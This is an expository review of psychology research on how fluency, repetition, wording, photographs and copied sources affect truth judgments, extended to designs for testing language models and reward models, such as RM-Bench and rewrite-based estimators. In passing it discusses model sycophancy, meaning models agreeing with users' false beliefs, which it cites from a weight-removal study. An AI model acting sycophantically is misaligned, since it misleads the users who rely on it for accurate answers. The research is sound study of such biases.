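In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people believe a statement more when its wording is concrete. "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" is more concrete than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", because "wrote" describes an action that a reader can picture. Both statements are false, since Lessing wrote the play. The experiment had only 46 participants, and the effect size was 0.48, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.78.

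Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the 2010 experiment with about five times as many people. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They translated the original 52 trivia statements from German, and the 2010 paper's first author checked the translations. Four students who did not know the hypothesis rated the wording from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract). The concrete versions averaged 1.67 and the abstract ones 3.27, so the manipulation was strong.

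Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), and the researchers discarded answers to any item that a participant claimed to know already. They did this once on paper in British and American classrooms and once online:

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Concrete wording | Abstract wording | Effect size (dz) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
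| Classroom | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

The effect size dz is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person, so it is not directly comparable with the d and g values for repetition. Neither result was statistically significant, and both confidence intervals end below 0.228, the smallest effect the planned sample had a 95% chance of detecting. A tiny effect is still possible, but one as large as the original estimate is very unlikely.

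Some of the original statements concerned places and culture close to Switzerland, where Hansen and Wänke had run their study, so Henderson and colleagues considered whether the content was too remote for the new participants. They replaced these statements with ones more familiar to British or American readers and found effect sizes of 0.10 in the classroom and 0.06 online. By 2018, other papers had cited the original study 102 times, including work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony, but no independent team had replicated it.

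### Names and accents

In 2014 Newman, Sanson and others attributed trivia claims to people with foreign names. Participants rated the claims as truer when the name was easy to pronounce.

In the best-known accent experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) had native and foreign-accented speakers read trivia statements aloud. Listeners rated the statements as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. The experimenters had told listeners that the speakers were only reading what they had been given, so their accents gave no clue to what they knew. This gave listeners less reason to distrust accented speakers, but prejudice could still have affected the ratings, so accent is a less clean test of fluency than print colour. Later attempts to find the accent effect have had mixed results.

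### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph that makes a claim easier to picture can make people more likely to believe it, even if the photograph isn't evidence for the claim. In 2012, Newman, Garry and three other researchers showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work and some without. One group judged the claim "This person is alive" and another judged "This person is dead". For unfamiliar names, a photograph made people more likely to answer "true" to either claim, so the photographs did not just make the celebrities seem alive. A short verbal description had a similar effect, so the cause need not be specific to pictures.

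Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) repeatedly replicated the finding that related photographs raise belief in claims. For example, participants saw "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" next to a photograph of macadamia nuts. Photographs raised belief when the same person judged some claims with photographs and some without, but made no difference when one group saw a photograph with every claim and another group saw none. Fluency can explain this if people respond to how easy a claim is to process compared with the other claims they see.

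Two later experiments, with 1,200 people in total, used comparisons of the form "A is larger than B" to test whether people instead take the photograph as weak evidence. If so, a picture of either A or B should increase acceptance of the claim. Pictures of A increased acceptance only when A was otherwise hard to visualize, and pictures of B reduced it when A was easy to visualize. Readers need to think of A first, so a picture of B probably interferes with that.

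*The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports six more experiments, all preregistered. People again judged claims true more often when the claims came with uninformative photographs, but the effect varied from claim to claim.

### Hard-to-read type and careful thought

If easy print makes people less critical, difficult print might make them think harder. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre reported evidence for this in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three problems with tempting wrong answers. One problem asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake after 48 days. The answer is 47 days, but many people say 24. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those given a normal font.

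*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. The 3,657 people who saw a normal font solved an average of 1.43 problems, and the 3,710 who saw a difficult font solved 1.42. About 70% of these people came from a single online experiment, but the result was the same when the researchers gave each experiment equal weight. Only the original study found a significant benefit.

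They also found a likely reason for the original result. The whole benefit came from one problem, about machines making widgets, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font had solved. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If the 20 students had solved it at that rate, the difference between the fonts would not have been significant.

Alter and colleagues later suggested that difficult fonts help only people with the ability to benefit from extra thought. In one of several tests of this idea, Meyer and colleagues told participants in two experiments that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. They then looked only at the 2,145 people who solved all three problems after this hint, since these people had the necessary ability. Before the hint, they had solved an average of 2.46 problems with the normal font and 2.45 with the difficult one. Sirota,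 Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

Difficult fonts slowed people down, from about 50 to 53 seconds, but people may have spent the extra time deciphering the letters. Meyer and colleagues thought slower reading might still help memory, since several groups had reported such a benefit. In *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, Taylor, Sanson and colleagues found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to be hard to read so that people would remember more.

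People still repeat the original claim despite this evidence. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins (2025) found it in a new *Harvard Business Review* article, offered as advice for designers of AI transcription tools. By November 2025, the 2007 paper had 1,442 citations, while the two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139.

### How well the effects have held up

The photograph effect has the strongest evidence, because researchers have replicated it many times, including in preregistered experiments. However, it depends on people seeing some claims with photographs and others without. The rhyme effect has the next strongest evidence, although far fewer experiments have tested it and the main two come from the same pair of researchers. The results for mirrored phrases make it more plausible that style can affect truth judgments, but they suggest a much smaller effect.

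Colour contrast is harder to rank because it has more published support than rhyme, but the latest experiments found no effect on truth ratings even though the print clearly affected reading speed. There is little evidence on names, and the evidence on accents is inconsistent. Concrete wording ranks below all of these because its only close replications found almost no effect. Morris's quiz is too weak to rank typefaces. The idea that difficult fonts improve reasoning has failed most clearly, but it concerns problem solving, so its failure does not settle whether clear print makes statements more believable.

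None of these effects is as well established as the effect of repetition. In Hassan and Barber's two experiments, a single earlier exposure raised truth ratings by 0.51 and 0.62 points on a six-point scale, whereas concrete wording raised them by 0.03 points on the same scale. In *Dispelling illusions of truth*, Henderson (2021) is confident in the effect of repetition but sees reason to be sceptical of truth effects that rely on subtle manipulations.

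Repetition may have a stronger effect on truth ratings than clear print because, besides making a statement easier to read, it can make people recognize the statement or strengthen the connections between its ideas in memory, which clear print does not do. But repetition may also just make statements easier to process than clear print does. To find out, researchers would have to match clear print and repetition for how much they ease processing, then see whether the truth ratings still differed.

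## When relying on fluency is an error, and what the same error would be in a machine

Believing a statement more because it is easy to process is not necessarily a mistake. If easy statements were true more often than difficult ones, ease would be a sensible cue for someone with no better evidence. Whether relying on it is an error therefore depends on how well ease predicts truth and on what the person knows about why the statement is easy to process.

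### Why ease carries some information

A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so unless one falsehood becomes established, a person should encounter the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, give the example of the Great Pyramid, which is now 138.75 metres tall but whose height people could get wrong in any number of ways.

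Familiarity can point to the truth even when most people are wrong. Suppose 100 people state the height of a pyramid. Forty give the right figure, and the other 60 are split evenly among 20 wrong ones. A listener hears the right figure 40 times and each wrong figure only three times, so the most familiar figure is the true one.

The advantage disappears if everyone who is wrong makes the same mistake, as with the camel's hump. It also requires a single right answer, which is why *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on repeated opinions, says the argument does not apply to them. The same arithmetic holds for a language model's training data. If half the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are split evenly among N different errors, a model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, as Krestnikov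 (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

Reber and Unkelbach also argue that people mostly say what they believe, so most of what a person hears should be true. They put the case formally with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that meeting a statement makes it equally easy to process whether it is true or false. P(easy | true) then equals P(easy | false), so P(true | easy) equals P(true), the share of these statements that are true. Suppose this share is 90% and people call familiar statements true 60% of the time, close to the 59% that Unkelbach and Stahl had measured. People would then be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. Reber and Unkelbach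 conclude that using fluency is justified as long as more than half of the statements a person has met are true.

This calculation supports relying on fluency less than it seems to. If true and false statements are equally easy, ease doesn't help tell them apart, and the advantage comes entirely from the assumption that 90% of the statements are true. Someone who ignored ease and called every statement true would also be right 90% of the time. The pyramid argument is more useful because it gives a reason for true statements to become easy more often than false ones.

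A reviewer of the paper suggested a calculation that does include this difference. Suppose that one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements are easy, compared with only one in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement then has a 25% chance of being true. That is 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, but it is still probably false. Ease can therefore be strong evidence for a claim without justifying belief in it.

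All these numbers are illustrative. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that little research exists on how closely fluency and truth go together in everyday life. They also say the link may fail in advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat claims to persuade.

### Learning the opposite link

If people learn from experience that easy statements tend to be true, they should also be able to learn the reverse. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) used the colour-contrast training described earlier to teach one group that pale statements were true and another that clear ones were.

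Each group then applied the link it had learned when judging obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. Clear print was presumably equally easy for both groups to read, but they drew opposite conclusions from it.

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people could learn over a lifetime how to interpret fluency and still change that interpretation after a few minutes of training, because they probably learn the new rule only for the experiment. Similarly, experienced readers of murder mysteries know that the obvious solution is never right but do not apply this rule elsewhere. Reber and Unkelbach also cite a study by Skurnik and colleagues in which people who believed that most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood.

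In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl conclude that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people do not interpret this ease automatically. In principle, then, people who know that the ease is uninformative could ignore it.

### When relying on ease becomes an error

Relying on ease is an error when the judge has information showing that the ease came from something unrelated to truth. For example, someone who knows that a printer was running out of ink has no reason to doubt a statement because it came out pale.

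People can sometimes make this kind of correction. When asked which of two cities is larger, they often pick the one they recognize, which is sensible because newspapers write more about large cities. But Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Oppenheimer showing that people discount recognition when they know it has another cause, such as the nuclear accident that made Chernobyl famous.

By this standard, many experiments on repetition do not clearly show an error. The experimenter makes repetition unrelated to truth, but participants may not know that, and may reasonably judge the statements as they would outside the laboratory. A stronger test is to tell people which statements are false. In 1992, Begg and colleagues told participants that everything one voice said was true and everything another voice said was false. Participants later called statements from the "false" voice true more often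 than new statements. This result is not typical, since such labels reversed the effect on average in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Begg's participants had apparently forgotten which voice said what. A language model can have both the claim and its label in the prompt when it rates the claim, so forgetting is a less plausible explanation if it makes the same mistake.

### Counting copies as evidence

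Copied evidence shows how large the error can be. Suppose a source reports a claim as true 70% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. One report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a second, independent report multiplies them by 2.3 again. A copy that someone would have made whether or not the claim was true leaves the odds unchanged, so counting it as an independent report overstates them by a factor of about 2.3.

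| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 2.3 | 70% |
| One report copied five times | 2.3 | 70% |
| Two independent reports | 5.4 | 84% |
| Five copies wrongly counted as independent | 69 | 98.6% |

Two independent reports are better evidence than any number of copies of a single report. Someone who counts five copies of a report as five independent reports becomes almost certain of a claim that still has a 30% chance of being false.

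Real copies can be evidence that a report is true if the people who made them checked it first. Suppose five editors considered the article, each was 1.5 times as likely to reprint it if it was true, and all five reprinted it. Together with the original report, their decisions would multiply the odds that it was true by about 18. To show that trusting copies is an error, an experiment therefore has to make clear that nobody checked the report before copying it.

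In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four positive articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one negative article. Compared with people who read one article on each side, the four-expert group was 15 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and the one-expert group was 13 points more confident.

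Participants might have assumed that four journalists had each vetted the expert. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays about a tax policy, since students were unlikely to have verified anything. The increases were 12 and 11 points. People did not distinguish between the two kinds of agreement even right after saying that independent sources were more believable, which suggests they knew the rule but did not apply it.

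Later results are less clear. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to replicate *The Illusion of Consensus*, which failed. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten supporting posts in a debate about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising only for people who saw different experts.

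Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people double-count information from overlapping sources. They scored each participant from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 in their main experiment but 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. People seem able to correct for the overlap when they can easily see it.

These experiments do not measure how much of the mistake comes from fluency. Reading a claim several times makes it more familiar, which could explain the mistake, but participants may instead have reasoned badly about what agreement between sources implies.

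### Three strengths of analogy

"Language models make the same error" could mean at least three things, each needing more evidence than the one before.

The easiest claim to test is that a model shows the *same pattern of responses* as people, for example by giving a claim a higher truth rating when the prompt contains it five times. Researchers only have to vary the number of repetitions and record the ratings. But the pattern can have a different explanation in a model than in people. Five copies also make the prompt longer, and the model might give a different rating because its instructions are now further from the question.

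A stronger claim is that a model makes the *same misuse of a cue*. This requires evidence that the feature usually goes with truth, and that the model still relies on it when the prompt shows it is uninformative. For example, a model uses repetition well if it raises its rating after five independent reports but not after five pages labelled as copies of one report. If it raises its rating just as much for the labelled copies, it is making the error in the table above.

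The strongest claim is that the model's error has the same kind of internal cause as the human error. Some quantity inside the model would have to do what fluency is thought to do in people. Repetition, simple wording and familiar phrasing would all have to change that quantity, and it would have to change the truth rating in turn. To test this, researchers would need to find the quantity and alter it directly while keeping the prompt the same.

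*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) used this sort of intervention on a related bias. Removing a tiny set of weights that made models agree with users' false beliefs also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Prompting alone could not have shown that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights.

Comparing inner causes is even harder because psychologists disagree about the cause in people. *Illusory implications* discusses another explanation, Gilbert's proposal that people believe every idea at first and need extra effort to reject it. If he is right, repetition could raise truth ratings even if fluency played no part.

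The analogy between human and machine errors has to be stronger for some uses than for others. A developer choosing an LLM judge may only need to know whether repetition or bold type changes its verdicts. Someone who expects a remedy that works on people to work on the judge assumes a closer resemblance between the two.

### What could take the place of fluency in a model

One candidate for a machine counterpart of fluency is the number of times a claim appears in the prompt. This number is easy to vary, and models respond to how a prompt divides up its evidence. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that one source had more influence on four models when its text was split into several records. But in people, repetition is only a cause of fluency, so an effect of repetition on a model would not show whether something like fluency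 produced it.

Text probability, usually measured as perplexity, is a closer match to fluency itself. Like fluency, it depends on long-term experience (the training data) and recent context. It combines the effects of familiar words, common phrasing and earlier mentions in a single number. Researchers still have to test whether this probability affects the truth rating.

If people choose answers partly because they are easy to read, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to give higher scores to short paragraphs or bullet points, even if they are no easier for the model to process. The model would then show the same pattern of responses as people, but any ease of processing would have occurred in the people who rated the answers.

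### The missing feeling of ease

The error in relying on fluency is that a judgment changes with something known to be uninformative, and a machine could make that error without feeling anything. A calculator that multiplied the odds by 69 for five copies of one report would be just as wrong as a person who did. Processing fluency involves a feeling, and there is no good reason to think that a language model feels that anything is easy, which is a good objection to claiming that models and people share an experience.

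Researchers also disagree about whether the feeling is part of fluency. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines fluency as a subjective experience, whereas *Affectivism about intuitions*, a philosophical paper, treats it as the relative speed of a mental process, which can then cause a feeling. A machine could in principle have fluency in the second sense, but a standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for a predictable token as for a surprising one, so speed is a poor counterpart to human fluency. The probability the model assigns to a token is a better counterpart, although it is neither a speed nor a feeling.

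The objection matters more for explanations and remedies. In the usual account, people mistake a feeling of ease for a sign of truth, so telling them where the feeling came from may help. If a model has no such feeling, that account cannot explain its errors, and if the same remedy worked on the model, it would have to work for a different reason.

### Similar biases and how to tell them apart

Several other biases can make a repeated or well-presented claim seem truer. Some are reasonable habits in the right circumstances, and they call for different remedies, so it helps to test for each one separately from the effect of repetition or presentation.

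Majority following means responding to how many sources agree, regardless of how often each one repeats the claim. To separate it from the effect of repetition, an experimenter can show a claim three times, either under one person's name or under three different names. Truth ratings should be higher with three names if raters follow the majority, and the same if only repetition matters. Pillai and Fazio used this design with news headlines in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*. Repetition raised truth ratings by about the same amount in both conditions, so the effect in people does not seem to depend on a majority. The same design would work for a language model.

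Deference to authority depends on who makes the claim. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* notes that people rate the same claim as truer when it comes from an expert than when it comes from a less credible source. A test can show the claim once in each of two prompts, attributed to a medical textbook in one and an anonymous forum post in the other. The wording stays the same, so any difference must come from the source.

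Sycophancy, as it is often called, is a tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe. Suppose the user says a claim is false, and the prompt contains either one or five labelled copies of an article supporting it. A model that only follows the user should give the claim the same low rating both times. If the rating rises with the number of copies, the model has a repetition bias that sycophancy cannot explain. The two biases may still share a cause, since Shapira and colleagues argue that models agree with users' false beliefs partly because they generally give too much weight to claims in their context.

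Ease of processing can increase liking as well as belief, as Wänke and Hansen (2015) describe, and the mere exposure effect concerns liking. A single question about how good something is may therefore mix the two. Repeating a negative claim separates them. Suppose a prompt repeats the claim that a certain kettle leaks, and the experimenter asks how likely the kettle is to leak and how good it is. Mere exposure should make the kettle seem better, while believing the claim more should make it seem more likely to leak and probably worse.

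A reward model gives each answer only one score, which doesn't separate accuracy from other qualities such as layout. If it scores a bulleted answer above a plain one with the same content, it may simply reflect that people find bullet points more useful, which is not an error about truth. It would be more serious if bullet points raised a false answer above a true one. Even then, the score alone would not show whether the model had treated the false answer as more accurate or had given layout more weight than accuracy.

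## Experimental designs that can be used on models

A researcher can use most of the standard human experiment to test whether repetition makes a language model rate a claim as truer. The researcher has to replace the parts that depend on human memory, and needs a different design to test the effects of presentation.

### The exposure-and-test design

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, participants first sorted 64 statements, half true and half false, into topics such as geography or sports. Sorting made them read each statement without judging its truth, which matters because people may try to repeat a rating they have already given. They then rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones, in random order.

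Researchers usually choose the statements by first testing them on a separate group of people, which is called norming. Ye and colleagues describe two standards. A statement is ambiguous if participants are unlikely to know whether it is true, and neutral if people are equally likely to accept its true and false versions. Statements that meet either standard leave room for ratings to rise or fall.

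Researchers also counterbalance the statements, repeating different ones for different participants. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, for example, half of the participants saw one set of 30 statements during exposure and the other half saw a different set. All participants then judged all 60 statements.

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes two ways to measure the illusory truth effect. A between-items measure compares ratings of repeated and new statements at test. A within-items measure compares ratings of the same statement at exposure and at test. The within-items measure controls for differences between statements, but it requires people to rate truth at exposure, which nearly eliminated the effect in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis.

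Language models allow a cleaner comparison of new and repeated statements than people do, because a person who has read a statement cannot go back to not having read it. A researcher can ask a model to judge a statement that appeared earlier in the prompt, then ask about the same statement in a separate prompt where it did not. The model has no memory of one prompt when it processes the other, so the same statement can be tested as both new and repeated on the same model.

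### Moving the design to a language model

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) considered several ways to run the experiment on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They rejected the most obvious one, showing the model the statements in one conversation and testing it in another, because nothing from the first conversation would carry over to affect the ratings. That design could work only on a chatbot with a memory feature that pastes notes from old conversations into new ones.

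Griffin and colleagues also rejected fine-tuning, which here means further training the model on the statements. Fine-tuning does leave a trace, because it changes the model's weights, but they thought it was more like asking people about facts learned at school than like showing them a statement shortly before a test. Fine-tuning also trains the model to produce the statement, whereas a person in the exposure phase only reads it.

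The remaining option is to put the exposure and the test in the same context. In one study, GPT-3 first rated 32 statements, each on one of four qualities: truth, interest, sentiment or importance. The researchers then wrote a new prompt that listed these ratings and asked for another 32 ratings, 16 of statements from the first task and 16 of new ones. They repeated this with 1,000 different arrangements of statements, which they called simulated participants, and gave the same arrangements to 1,000 people.

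Each of the 16 repeated statements had a different combination of the quality rated at exposure and the quality rated at test, drawn from the same four qualities. Only three statements were therefore rated for truth at test and for another quality at exposure, as in the usual human experiment, which is one reason the researchers needed so many simulated participants. The exposure is also more than simple repetition, because the list of earlier ratings shows the model both the statement and a judgment of it.

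In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) used a more natural form of exposure. They told four models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. Each model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones in the same conversation.

Neither design has a close equivalent to the delay between exposure and test in human experiments. Waiting an hour before sending the next message makes no difference to a language model. A researcher can put unrelated text between the exposure and the test, but the earlier statement remains in the input word for word. Adding this text can show whether distance weakens the effect of repetition, but not what happens when a judge forgets where a statement came from.

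The number of repetitions is easier to vary with models than with people. Almost all human studies use three or fewer, according to Hassan and Barber, while a prompt can contain hundreds. More repetitions make the prompt longer, so the comparison prompt should include enough unrelated text to match its length.

Researchers also have to norm the statements on the model they are testing, because its knowledge may differ from people's. On a six-point scale, people gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, but GPT-3 gave it 6.0, the highest possible, so repetition could not have raised its rating.

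To describe how the effect varies between statements, Griffin and colleagues fitted a line to the average ratings:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average rating when repeated, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the rise in rating for a statement first rated 3.5. The tilt is how much the rise changes for each extra point of original rating. With an invented offset of 0.5 and tilt of −0.2, a statement rated 2 would rise to 2.8, but one rated 5 would rise only to 5.2.

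A negative tilt can appear even if repetition affects believable statements as much as less believable ones. Ratings near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and a statement whose first average rating was high partly by chance will tend to get a lower average the next time.

### Why other qualities need ratings too

Repetition might raise all of a model's ratings, not only its truth ratings. The model might rate anything familiar more favourably, as in the mere exposure effect, or choose higher numbers after seeing a statement several times. To check this, both teams also collected ratings of interest, importance and sentiment, known as discriminant ratings. If repetition affects judgments of truth specifically, it should raise the truth ratings alone, or at least more than the others.

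Griffin and colleagues found that repetition raised only truth ratings, in both people and GPT-3, while Bouleimen and colleagues found that the pattern varied by model. A mixed pattern is hard to interpret. If all four ratings rise but truth ratings rise most, repetition may have affected both judgments of truth and general evaluation. A one-point rise in truth ratings may not be larger than a half-point rise in interest ratings, because the two scales measure different things.

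Sentiment is the least useful of the three comparisons. Its scale runs from very sad to very cheerful, so it measures the mood of a statement rather than how much the judge likes it. Asking the judge directly how much it likes the statement would be a better test of the mere-exposure effect.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A judge that calls repeated statements true more often than new ones may have become worse at telling true from false, or may just need less evidence to say "true". Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each statement gives the judge some amount of evidence, that true statements give more on average, and that the judge says "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

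Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for true and false statements, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, the share of true statements that the judge calls true. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of false statements that the judge calls true. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.65) is about 0.39 and z(0.35) is about −0.39. A negative c means the judge leans towards "true".

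The table shows invented results for new statements and two possible results for repeated ones:

| Statements | True ones called true | False ones called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Repeated, result A | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Repeated, result B | 70% | 55% | 0.40 | −0.33 |

In result A, repetition shifted response bias and left sensitivity almost unchanged. If half the statements are true, the judge is right 65% of the time with both new and repeated statements. In result B, the bias is similar but sensitivity has fallen by about half, and the judge is right only 57.5% of the time. A stricter threshold could undo the change in result A but not restore the sensitivity lost in result B.

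The conclusion can depend on the theory behind the measure. A 30-point gap between the hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of 0.77 when the rates are 65% and 35%, but 1.26 when they are 95% and 65%. In the knowledge-first model, the same gap always means the same amount of knowledge.

Experimenters can choose between theories by plotting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the judge's readiness to say "true" varies. If repetition only changes response bias, the results for new and repeated statements should lie on the same curve. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested this in three experiments by changing the share of true statements at the test. The results favoured a loss of discrimination, but a pure change in bias could also explain them if people know true statements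 better or worse than false ones, so the question is still open even for people.

A similar method works on language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were AI-written and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. This moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. Averaged over all 72, the criterion changed by 1.19, while d′ changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In the other 24 comparisons, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. A model's criterion therefore depends on its prompt, but an unchanged criterion may only mean that the model's answers were already nearly all the same.

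Extreme answers also make d′ and c hard to interpret. If a judge calls every true statement true, the hit rate is 1 and z is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of true statements. The corrected z then depends on how many true statements were tested. With 20 hits out of 20, the corrected rate is 0.976 and z is about 2.0, while with 200 out of 200, z is about 2.8.

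The correction also cannot recover information missing from the answers. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), hit rates were so close to 1 that only the false-alarm rate could vary. Both d′ and c then depended on the false-alarm rate alone, so they could not separate sensitivity from bias. Using harder statements would help, as would recording the probability the model assigns to "true" instead of just its answer.

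### Crossing correctness with presentation

Repetition is only one of the features that could mislead a judge. To study presentation, a researcher can write four answers to the same question: a correct one and an incorrect one, each in a plain and a polished version. This is a crossed design, because every level of correctness appears with every level of presentation. Here are some invented reward model scores for answers about what a camel stores in its hump:

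| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (fat) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Incorrect (water) | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Polishing the answers raises the reward model's score for the correct one by 0.8 and for the incorrect one by 1.2. The model still scores the correct answer higher when both answers have the same style. But it scores the polished incorrect answer 0.4 points above the plain correct one, which means a 60% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. A test that compared only answers in the same style would have missed this error. The same four answers, a plain and a polished version of each, can also be used to test an LLM judge by having it compare them in pairs.

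*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models, is a larger version of this design. Many earlier tests took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. The RM-Bench researchers mostly used GPT-4o to write both answers. For chat questions, they had it insert factual errors into correct answers, and people then checked both versions. For mathematics and programming, they generated several solutions to each problem and picked one right and one wrong. For safety questions, the better answer is instead the one that rightly helps or refuses.

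In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing one word, "superposition" to "entanglement", made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

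| Correct answer | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy condition, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal condition, the styles match, and in the hard condition, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model whose scores did not depend on style would be about equally accurate in all three. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports accuracies of 87.6% (easy), 70.6% (normal) and 42.4% (hard) for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 50%, so in the hard condition the model scored the incorrect answer higher more often than not.

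The comparisons are called "easy" and "hard" on the assumption that models prefer elaborate answers. But SOLAR-10.7B, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it preferred plainer answers. The gap between the two scores, in either direction, is therefore a better measure of style bias than the hard score alone.

RM-Bench does not completely separate presentation from content. GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so they contain less information. In the chat questions, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in the detailed style. A reward model that prefers a detailed answer may be responding to the extra facts, although it should still detect when the main claim is wrong. Comparing the detailed answers with and without formatting is a fairer test of presentation,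 because the instruction was to remove only the Markdown. Lengths differ slightly even in the normal condition, where the incorrect detailed answers in the chat questions average 406 tokens, 55 more than the correct ones.

### Rewriting twice

Researchers often use a language model to make matched pairs, because writing thousands by hand would take too long. But a model told to change only one feature often changes others too. It may correct the spelling or smooth out an awkward sentence, and a reward model may respond to those changes instead of the intended one.

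When a language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it can also correct spelling and smooth sentences. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, which deals with this by rewriting each answer twice. To measure the effect of a long answer's length, for example, researchers have a language model shorten the answer and then lengthen the shortened version. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites should have the same corrections and smoother sentences, so the effects of these changes cancel out.

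Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. A misspelled review beginning with "It" received a reward of −7.6. The reward rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with "Great" and corrected the typos without being asked. It stayed at −5.6 when a second rewrite changed the opening back to "It".

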